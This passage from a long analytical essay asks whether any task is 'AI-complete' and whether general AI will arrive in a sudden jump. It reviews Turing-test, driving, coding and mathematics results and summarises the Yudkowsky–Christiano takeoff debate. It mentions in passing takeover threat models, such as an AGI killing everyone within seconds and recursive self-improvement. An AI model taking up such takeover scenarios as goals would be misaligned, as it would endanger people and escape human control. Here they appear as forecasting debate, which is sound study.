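Yampolskiy's proof made the Turing test the central case. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes judged which was the person. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed 1,023 games.

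The researchers told all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them useful background such as recent news. For some games, they also gave the models the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as well. Its low score is evidence that interrogators were not guessing at random, since random guessing would have let it win half its games. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

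| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did, but undergraduates could tell both models from people when the models had no persona. Alan Turing's 1950 forecast was less demanding. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without a persona, as interrogators over both groups were right in 64% of those games.

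Yampolskiy's proof assumed that the judge could put any problem to the witness, but these judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The median game had eight messages. One of the more reliable signs that a witness was human was not knowing something any AI should know, so a machine that proved a theorem on request would have given itself away. The result is therefore little evidence about specialist work, which in March 2025 still needed people nearly everywhere. It also undermines another of Yampolskiy's candidates for an AI-complete task, judging a Turing test, because most of these human judges could no longer do it.

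### Driving

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had promised self-driving cars for years, said in a 2022 interview that making cars drive themselves had turned out to require solving AI for the real world. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had been carrying passengers in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020, and it later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars generated 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

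By that measure the cars are better than people, though only in the areas Waymo has mapped and with remote workers on call. When the software can't interpret a scene, such as an odd road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path while the software keeps driving. This division of work resembles what Mallery expected in 1988 for language work, with a human share that keeps shrinking but has not yet reached zero.

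### Programming

In 2012 no program could do programming outside what Yampolskiy called "strictly restricted domains". His example of a student assignment was to write a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Students have to infer unstated requirements, such as that the program should reply in less than a minute. Language models now do such assignments easily. His example of an assignment beyond human ability was to write a program that passes the Turing test. People have since done this too, if training a network and giving it a persona counts as writing a program.

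Professional work is a stricter standard. On October 27, 2026, Cognition, a company that makes AI coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades a proposed software change by whether the project's maintainer would accept it. This comes closer to Yampolskiy's definition than a test of whether the code runs, because maintainers also care about requirements that nobody wrote down. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. Maintainers reject plenty of human work too, so the score alone doesn't show that the model is worse than human programmers. But someone still has to review its changes, because a project that accepted them all unread would take in a lot of code its maintainer would have rejected.

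### Original mathematics

Machines reached first-rate mathematics, one of Chow's two candidates along with great novels, over about six months in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem to be resolved this way, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* in Smithsonian magazine.

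In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American covered the dispute over credit, in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. In October the company released 706 significant results at once.

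Then, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given number.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two tools had also confirmed that the theorem matched the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo found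 no errors in the 175,187 files and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

Alpöge played a large part in the proof, choosing the problem, finding two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and steering the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. In his announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that from there Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude proposed chaining together √X constructions called theta lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X. Theta lifts belong to a branch of number theory in which Alpöge has little expertise, so he could hardly have supplied that step. His timeline runs from October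 6, when OpenAI announced a result he built on, to November 16.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, infers that current AI could not have solved it alone. An attempt that Anthropic described in August gives this some support. Claude was asked to try the Riemann hypothesis and did not prove it, but raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2% and recommended that a human number theorist check the result. Other results to build on appeared between the two attempts, so comparing them doesn't show how much the human contributed.

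The solution has also not been fully explained, which matters if first-rate mathematics includes making other mathematicians understand. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. People have to understand this solution to learn whether it does. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

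### The record side by side

| Task | Who nominated it | Human level | What still needed people then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted words | von Ahn and colleagues (2003), as hard | 2014: 99.8% solved | Nearly all other cognitive work |
| Vision | Raymond (1991) | 2015, for naming objects: 4.9% errors against 5.1% | Explaining a scene |
| Go | Chow (2007), who doubted it | 2016: 4–1 against Lee Sedol | Everything except Go |
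| Driving | Musk (2022) | By 2024, in mapped areas: fewer insurance claims | Remote help, other roads |
| Translation | Yampolskiy (2012) | About 2024, for common languages | Poetry, rare languages, most office work |
| Turing test | Yampolskiy (2012) | 2025: 73% of games in Jones and Bergen | Most specialist work |
| Original mathematics | Chow (2007) | 2026, with a human partner: Riemann hypothesis | Guidance, explanation, review of code |
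| Programming | Yampolskiy (2012), as AI-hard | Unclear: 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 in November 2026 | Review |

### The case that none of them was complete

If a task needs general intelligence, the first machine to do it should be able to do everything else. AlphaGo, the captcha reader and the ImageNet networks were each useless outside a narrow field, which shows that their tasks did not need general intelligence. The captcha reader came twelve years before the Riemann proof, and the last column of the table still contains a good deal of work in every row.

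The later rows need more care because GPT-4.5 and Claude are general-purpose systems that do far more than the task in question. There are still gaps in what they can do. Williams thinks AI models might solve the toughest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn as saying that solving the hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract better or work out a corporate tax return.

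The order in which AI completed the tasks also fits the label poorly. Chow had wondered whether the only AI-complete tasks were those that take large communities of people years of work. Mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and AI settled it after about six weeks of recorded steps. Yet software maintainers still have mixed reactions to AI-written changes that a programmer might finish in an afternoon. How hard a task was for people was a poor guide to what else a machine would be able to do by the time it succeeded.

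### The case that the methods carried over

The record looks different under Chow's definition, which requires only that the methods carry over. In 2007, Chow gave Go and literary translation as examples of what neural networks couldn't do. Neural networks have since mastered Go and become the best machine translators. The technique that Harris thought would be cheating was the one that worked for every task in the table.

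"Neural networks" is a broad category, though, and the systems of the mid-2010s had little else in common. AlphaGo's makers could not have turned it into a translator. The stronger evidence comes from after 2023, when large language models reached or approached human level in translation, conversation, programming and mathematics within about three years. Sometimes adapting a model to a task was trivial. Jones and Bergen raised the share of Turing test conversations in which GPT-4.5 was judged human from 36% to 73% by giving it a persona, with no new training. Claude wrote formal proofs in Lean using the same general skills it uses to write software.

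This makes one of Marcus's comparisons doubtful. He likens the Riemann proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. But Claude was already a general product before it did number theory, unlike Deep Blue, which was built to play chess.

Marcus's better argument is about Lean itself. Mathlib contains over two million lines of formal mathematics, which hundreds of people or more wrote over several years, and Lean gives a program immediate feedback on whether a step is valid. Nothing similar exists for medicine or business. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI safety advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws an alarming conclusion from almost the same premise. He expects the methods to generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and thinks this includes making AI better at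 making AI. Both men think the methods suit tasks with a clear test, but they disagree about how much important work has one.

Neither account quite fits translation and conversation, which have no equivalent of Lean. Models learned these tasks from the enormous quantity of text that people had written. A plausible guess is that current methods carry over well to tasks that have either a quick, reliable test or a large written record of people doing them, and less well to tasks with neither. Deciding whether two companies should merge may have neither, since the outcome takes years to appear and the people involved seldom write down what persuaded them.

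There is also a catch for anyone who wants to predict a jump. Success at translation did not *cause* success at mathematics. Developers trained the same models on material from many fields, and ability in each field rose at its own pace. That fits Chow's definition, but it doesn't make any one of the tasks a trigger for the others. (Success rates across ordinary work tasks, treated in the section on whether ability rises steadily or in jumps, bear on this more directly.)

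### "Only restricted versions"

Defenders of the label can reply, as Groppe and Jain did in 2024, that AI systems have solved only restricted versions of AI-complete problems. This is fair for several rows of the table. ImageNet had 1,000 categories, WMT covered eleven pairs of languages, the Turing test used ordinary judges and lasted five minutes, and Waymo's cars drive only in certain areas. The reply fails for Go, where AlphaGo played the full game against one of the best players alive. It also fails for mathematics, because the Riemann hypothesis is not an easy version of a harder problem, though one could object that Claude had help.

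A restriction on what counts as AI-complete is more credible if someone stated it before machines succeeded at the task. In 2012, Yampolskiy distinguished isolated quiz questions from questions that depend on the earlier conversation. Machines later managed the second kind, and readers could recognize this because he had already drawn the distinction. If defenders of a claim add a new restriction after each success, no result could contradict it.

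If machines can do restricted versions of the task that cover most of the translation people pay for, perfect translation may still be AI-complete, but little translation will be left to automate when a machine achieves it.

### The AI effect

Some people suspect that sceptics relabel a task once a machine has done it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called this an "odd paradox" of the field, in which each success stops counting as intelligence and researchers are left with only the unsolved problems. The pattern, known as the AI effect, is often summarised as AI being whatever hasn't been done yet. Reading printed text and recognising speech, for example, were once central problems of AI and are now ordinary engineering. One proposed motive for the relabelling is that people want to keep human beings special.

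We can test the charge against what people wrote beforehand. It fails for Go, because Chow already doubted that the game was AI-complete nine years before AlphaGo's victory. It mostly fails for the Turing test, since Jones and Bergen cite critics from 1964 and 1995 who thought the test might be too easy because human judges are fallible. Marcus can also point to a 2024 prediction that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

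Chess is a clearer case of people changing their minds. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue then beat the world champion without being able to do anything else. It was honest to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence after that, because the prediction had failed.

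The AI effect concerns whether a machine's performance counts as intelligent, while AI-completeness concerns what else machines can do once they have solved the task. Someone could consider AlphaGo brilliant and still correctly observe that it did nothing for translation. The charge of relabelling has more force against people who treated a task as the decisive warning sign and then dismissed it once it was solved. According to Yudkowsky, the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as such a sign. Mowshowitz reports that forecasts on the site Metaculus put a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and in 2035 just before the announcement.

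### Which definitions survive

The Jargon File defines AI-complete tasks as those whose solution presupposes human-level AI. That is wrong about Go, captchas and the naming of objects, which machines can now handle without it. It is also wrong about the Turing test as Jones and Bergen ran it, unless GPT-4.5 counts as human-level AI in general. It has not been refuted for the full versions of vision, translation and driving, mainly because machines have not yet solved them.

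Von Ahn and colleagues' definition holds in every case because it implied nothing about other tasks. Shahaf and Amir's division of effort between human and machine fits driving best, because the change in driving has been in how much of a person's attention each trip requires.

Yampolskiy's definition fares worst on his main example, the Turing test. A machine passed a Turing test, but nobody could use it to solve every problem that people can solve. Jones and Bergen, who ran that test, did not compare the machine with the best human on each question, the stricter standard that would repair Yampolskiy's proof. His view that chess is not AI-complete has held up.

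Chow's definition correctly excludes Go, because the method AlphaGo used to solve it did not extend to translation. Conversation, programming and original mathematics may still meet the definition, since the same family of models works on all three. Adding a time limit makes this easier to test. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in March 2025, but twenty months later the best score Anthropic could report on FrontierCode 2.0 was 49.1%, so conversation was not complete relative to professional programming under a six-month limit. For original mathematics, the same limit ends on May 20, 2027, if a proof with a human partner counts. If developers using these methods have made a serious effort at contracts and tax returns by then and still can't match people at them, Chow's mathematical candidate will also have failed.

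## The argument for a sudden jump in ability, and the replies

None of the tasks in that record brought the rest of cognitive work with it when machines mastered it. The argument for a sudden jump can survive this, because it requires only that tasks of the right kind exist, whichever they turn out to be. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Some cognitive tasks need general intelligence.
2. Nearly every cognitive job contains at least one such task.
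3. General intelligence arrives as one capability. A machine either lacks it or has enough of it for all these tasks.
4. AI that lacks general intelligence can therefore automate jobs only in part, and AI that has it can automate them all.

The first chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a version of this argument about language. Bostrom reports a common view that human-level common sense and language understanding are AI-complete. On that view, anyone who builds an AI that understands language as well as an adult in all likelihood either has already built one that can do everything else human minds can do or is very close to doing so. Bostrom doesn't quantify how close, and the claim is about what machines could do, not when anyone would use them.

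Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the idea that AGI will arrive abruptly since at least 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected machines to improve as many separate tools and bodies of knowledge accumulated, without a decisive breakthrough. In 2021 Yudkowsky returned to the subject with two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo. He told Christiano that flawless machine translation could plausibly come years before AGI, but he expects a core of general reasoning, which humans have and chimpanzees lack, to appear suddenly. He didn't expect this jump in ability to lead employers to automate all their work. In his main scenario, the world economy grows at about 5% a year until an AGI kills everyone within seconds, before any firm has replaced its staff.

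The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that general intelligence arrives as one capability. If a third of cognitive jobs contained no task that needs general intelligence, machines would take over those jobs early, but the other two thirds would still be automated all at once. Even if specialised programs could in principle do every task, a sudden AGI would still automate all at once whatever those programs had not yet reached. But if general intelligence comes in degrees, and different tasks need different amounts of it, automation spreads task by task even if every job contains a hard task.

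The conclusion also leaves open how much such a machine would cost to run. As KatjaGrace pointed out in the reading group on Bostrom's book, "human-level" can mean that a machine matches people at any cost or that it matches them for what a person would cost to hire. A first AGI that cost $10,000 an hour to run could do every cognitive job but would replace almost nobody.

### How rare jumps are

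The main evidence on how often technologies jump comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of case studies that the research group last updated substantially in 2020. The group measures a discontinuity by how many years early a result arrives. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 units today, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between ten and a hundred years, and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it.

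The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and twelve (32%) contained at least one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for instance, put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. The AI trends were smoother. Ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contain no discontinuity of more than ten years. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular, also produced no such discontinuity in the ImageNet results when it won the contest in 2012, although there were only two earlier years to compare it with.

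These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, since AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain them. Even in those trends, an average of only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. A separate tally, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the rate 8%.

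AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* does not count the jump from zero that occurs when something new first appears. For example, when a factory makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. The arrival of general intelligence might be such a case if earlier machines have none of it. AI Impacts replies that an important novelty should also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that jumps in such measures are rare.

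People disagree about whether the history of bridges and telegraph cables is relevant to AI. In a 2021 discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, supposed that about one technology in twenty had an unusually abrupt effect, so he started from a 5% probability that AI would too. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, objected that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in the form of humans. He compared consulting the record of other technologies to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Shah replied that this would be fair if the human brain were a different kind of thing from a neural network, but he saw no reason to think it was. This disagreement matters more than the exact base rate. If general intelligence is more of what neural networks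 already have, the record of other technologies is a reasonable guide to AI.

### Sudden emergence and explosive growth

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two things people may mean when they predict a "hard takeoff". The first, sudden emergence, is a path on which AI systems matter little until a jump produces AGI. The second, an explosive aftermath, is very rapid growth in ability once AGI exists. The wiki page *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI". Only sudden emergence would take cognitive work from partial to full automation in one jump, because in an explosive aftermath machines can already do all of it.

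The best-known argument for rapid change, the intelligence explosion, mostly concerns what happens after AI becomes good at AI research. The AI improves AI, the improved AI does better research, and the cycle speeds up. AI Impacts notes that this is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. It also points out that positive feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate anything.

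Christiano similarly argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. In a nuclear pile, each neutron gives rise to k others on average. If k is 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after ten thousand generations. If k is 1.001, they become about 22 billion. A small difference in a feedback loop can therefore produce an enormous difference in results. How soon this happens depends on the length of a generation, though. A generation of neutrons takes a fraction of a second, but if a round of AI research took a year, a k of 1.001 would mean growth of 0.1% a year.

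The feedback loop may also start before AGI, because it requires only AI that is good at AI research. Such AI could exist while people still do most other cognitive work. Machines might then take over the remaining tasks within months through a fast but continuous rise in ability, with no single advance far above the trend.

### One simple algorithm

*Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) introduced AI Impacts' list of reasons to expect a jump despite the low base rate. Grace didn't yet find any of them very compelling, but suspected the list was missing something, because many people who had thought about the question gave a sudden change a substantial probability.

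One argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence might be simple. People can discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps one, and if the technology is valuable, each step is a large advance. AI Impacts gives three reasons for thinking intelligence is simple. Intelligence evolved relatively quickly. Many other intellectual activities might require little beyond the mental moves needed for Go. And deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might already be the algorithm for intelligence and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

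Not all of these grounds suggest a jump. If nobody has found the algorithm yet, discovering it could cause a jump. But if deep learning is the algorithm, the discovery has already happened, and adding hardware usually produces gradual progress. AI Impacts replies more generally that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare.

Christiano called the hypothetical missing piece a "secret sauce" and asked for historical examples. Yudkowsky offered several, including fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which astonished specialists. He added that a precursor with nearly all the ideas often achieves almost none of the results; for example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95%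 of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano answered that the Wright brothers' machine had to become much better before it was important, which is also why so few people were working on the problem. Larger rewards draw more people to search, which makes a small idea with a big effect less likely to go unnoticed. By this reasoning, a jump from a single idea has become less likely as more companies have joined the search for AGI, though it is still possible because even a crowded field can overlook something. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky allows that progress may look gradual in retrospect to people who know which measure to graph; forecasters have to choose the measure in advance.

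More hardware might also produce a jump. Human brains are larger than those of other apes, and if size explains the difference in ability, a larger AI might be disproportionately better. AI Impacts replies that developers would already be exploiting such an easy improvement. Yudkowsky imagined a project that first gets a general design to work and then gives it a hundred times as many processors. That could cause a jump, but only if the design itself appeared suddenly. If earlier designs benefited nearly as much from extra hardware, developers would have scaled those up first.

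### Humans and other apes

Yudkowsky relied most on the comparison with chimpanzees. They are close relatives of humans, yet only humans build nuclear plants, and the difference arose very quickly by evolutionary standards. If a small change to an ape's brain could have such a large effect, perhaps a small change to an AI program could too.

Christiano replied that "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, and the human advantage at those tasks is much less obvious. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can jump as a side effect of something else. But AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more steadily. AI Impacts infers that a breeder who selected for human-like success could probably have produced humanlike but somewhat less capable animals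 with chimp-sized brains.

Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows about minds. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Those few genes turned an ape that knew how to live as an ape into one whose descendants mastered chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of its ancestors had practised. He concluded that some modest change of design must bring many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He accepted that neural networks might improve more smoothly, because they can learn shallow patterns from far more data than any animal sees.

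In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo instead attributed part of the human leap to culture, which let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Ngo argued that humans would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had already had a culture to learn from. AI systems do have such a culture available, since they learn from what people have written. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages of its own, such as the possibility of running ever more of it, and that any complicated history is likely to contain some threshold.

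The comparison shows that a sudden, broad gain in ability is possible. But it is only one case from which to judge how likely such a gain is in AI, and the explanations for it have different implications. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, calls such arguments quite speculative and supports only a small shift towards expecting very fast change.

### Thresholds in value

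Even if AI improves smoothly, its value might jump suddenly. AI Impacts gives the example of a boat, where gradual improvements in range make no difference to a sailor until the boat can reach the next island, which makes a great difference. Similarly, AI that can do 99% of a job may be worth little until it can do the whole job, when it would be worth a worker's salary.

AI Impacts replies that a large jump in usefulness gives manufacturers an incentive to spend much more to reach it. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, and current guns fired at 100, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since they were thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per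 weight but not clearly cheaper for the destruction they caused. The group describes this reasoning as theoretical and is unsure how well the evidence supports it.

The reply defends only the claim that value grows smoothly, since the speed of the gun still jumps. If the first AI that can do a whole job unaided would earn a large reward, developers may spend heavily to reach it in one leap, and ability would then jump with little immediate effect on output. Christiano takes the incentive argument further, arguing that if a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could profitably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it. Yudkowsky accepted this on the condition that there is no sharp bend anywhere between technology and ability or between ability and its effects, so Christiano needs to show that there is none.

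A related argument places the threshold at the human level. People do nearly all the world's cognitive work, so an AI that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better might take over the whole market. But people differ in skill, and an AI that is better than an average bookkeeper may still be worse than a good one. It may also be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. AI Impacts sees no threshold here unless something forces employers to choose between a person and a machine for the whole job.

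Whether the jump is sudden also depends on how wide the range of human ability is. If the gap between a weak performer and the best in the world is tiny, AI will cross it almost at once. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he thought the range was a little wider than he used to think, because DeepMind's Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone.

Cheap copying looks at first like an even simpler source of a jump. Once a developer has one AGI, it can run as many copies as it has computers for, so machine intelligence might multiply overnight. The same is true of an audio player, though. A new one spreads to millions of computers, but each copy replaces a slightly worse player that was already there. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, and it is hard to see how it could create one. (Whether employers would take on ready-made AI workers all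 at once is a separate question.)

### People fill the gaps

The argument closest to the idea of AI-completeness starts from the premise that a machine's skills will be uneven. To replace a person completely, a machine must reach the human level at every skill the job requires. By the time its worst skill reaches that level, its others may be far beyond any human's. As KatjaGrace put it, the first "human-level" machine in this sense might look very superhuman. If employers could use none of its skills until it had all of them, they would see a huge leap in ability when it acquired the last one.

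Ngo gave the main reply, which is that people will always do whatever AI can't yet do. Suppose that developing a product takes a hundred different tasks. When AI can do five of them, people do the other ninety-five. The company benefits from each new task as soon as AI can do it, so AI takes over the work in stages rather than all at once, and the work speeds up at each stage. When AI learns the hundredth task, it takes over only that one, because it already does the other ninety-nine. AI Impacts makes the same point about cars. Computers became better than people at navigation long before they could drive, and drivers used them to navigate.

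This undermines the claim that one AI-complete task delays the automation of everything around it, but it does not rule out a jump in ability. If a true AGI appeared while AI could do only fifteen of the hundred tasks, machines could suddenly do the other eighty-five too. The gap-filling argument implies that partial automation will be useful. To conclude that it will also go far before AGI arrives, one has to assume that ability grows a few tasks at a time, which contradicts the sudden-emergence view.

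Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill the gaps but drew the opposite conclusion. Before AGI, he expected industries that were "mostly human plus one thing that pre-AGI does". He thought people would make money from them, but that the economy as a whole would change little until an AGI no longer needed it. Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the economy first. He proposed testing this by world output, which in a slow takeoff would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, published a report that measures takeoff by tasks instead, as the time it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. AI at every stage in between is valuable if people fill the gaps, but a sudden jump would skip most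 of those stages.

Christiano's test can mislead, because gradual progress in AI may not noticeably affect economic output until late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total growth is about 4% in the first year and under 7% in the third, but 37% in the seventh. The AI part grew at the same rate throughout, so abrupt growth in output would not by itself show that ability had jumped.

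Gap-filling helps least when the person's share of the work cancels out the machine's advantage. In AI Impacts' example, a computer reacts quickly but cannot drive safely, and a human who still has to steer cannot make use of its speed. Automatic emergency braking provides some of that benefit for one manoeuvre, but the full benefit requires software that can do all the driving. Some cognitive work is similar. A program's ability to answer ten thousand complaints an hour is of little use if a clerk must approve every answer, and an interpreter in a live negotiation can't stop after each sentence for a colleague to check it.

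When a person has to check each of a program's answers, output may jump once the checking stops, by an amount that depends on how long the checking took. The program's ability may have changed very little, since it could already write ten thousand answers an hour and has only become reliable enough to send them unchecked. This change often happens in stages. A manager who can tolerate some mistakes can have a clerk check every answer at first, then one in ten, then only those the program marks as doubtful. In driving, Waymo could reduce the human share to occasional remote help only once its software could drive safely by itself for most of a trip, and it crossed that threshold one mapped area at a time. The gap-filling argument is hard to sustain for work where speed is most of the benefit, mistakes are very harmful, and nobody can tell in advance which cases the machine will get wrong.

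### Whether general intelligence comes all at once

Christiano's most direct challenge to the idea of a single capability concerns "universality", his word for an AI's ability to keep learning and improving at anything. He argued that developers want useful systems, so if universality is very useful, they will build it in as early as possible, even if that makes the systems slower or more expensive. The first systems to have it would then be too weak, slow or expensive to compete with a human professional at most jobs, so early AI would not resemble a person with a handicap that shrinks until it vanishes one day.

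Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but denied that slow change follows. Someone might give the weak universal system a hundred times more computing power. The system might also combine its new generality with strengths that neural networks already have, such as the ability to master Go after a day of playing against itself, which no early human could do. General intelligence could therefore start out weak and still reach the human level quickly. But this reply concedes that general intelligence may come in degrees, in which case the remaining dispute is about how fast AI passes through them.

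In 2021, Ngo argued that even people of well below average ability have the general intelligence that chimpanzees lack. If AI without it could outdo such people at science, he said, it would be odd for that AI to get stuck in the narrow gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected it would get stuck below the level of those people. By AI without general intelligence, he meant networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors. He thought GPT-3 produced rearranged sentences and had no more scientific talent than a calculator, and he did not believe that simply enlarging it would produce human-level performance.

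Developers still train language models by gradient descent, and in 2026 one of these models, working with a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis. If these models lack general intelligence, first-rate mathematics doesn't require it, and it is hard to say which tasks do. If they have it, it has not been enough to automate everything else, since the best score on FrontierCode 2.0 that month was still 49.1%. Either way, the threshold for a sudden jump must be higher than Yudkowsky put it in 2021. Shah's view that AGI would be more of the same kind of thing has held up better, since developers have changed how they train neural networks but have not had to replace them.

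Some of Yudkowsky's expectations held up. He thought it would be strange for AIs that could converse like people and run their own companies to stay bad at science for long, and only twenty months separate GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test from the Riemann proof. He could also point out that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and that he had in mind inventing whole new sciences as well as solving known problems. Forecasters' surprise at the Riemann proof does not settle whether there was a sudden jump, because AI Impacts measures a discontinuity against a trend, not against expectations, and a conjecture goes from unproved to proved only once.

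The premise could still be true of a future threshold, such as the ability to learn an unfamiliar job in a few weeks, as a new employee does. The size of the jump would then depend on how many tasks other AI had already taken over. A single advance that raised performance on many unrelated tasks at once would be evidence for such a threshold, and measured success rates can show whether that has happened.

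## Whether ability rises steadily or in jumps across tasks

Steady improvement can look like a jump to people who see only finished jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. If a machine gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the whole job with probability p¹⁰⁰. At 95% per step it completes 0.6% of such jobs, at 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. An employer who sees only the finished jobs would think a useless machine had become dependable, even though its accuracy on single steps rose by only 4.9 percentage points.

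| Steps right | 10-step job | 100-step job | 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Under this rule, halving the error rate doubles the length of job a machine can manage. When the error rate e is small, the machine has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. If developers halved the error rate every few months, the manageable length would double just as often, without any unusual advance.

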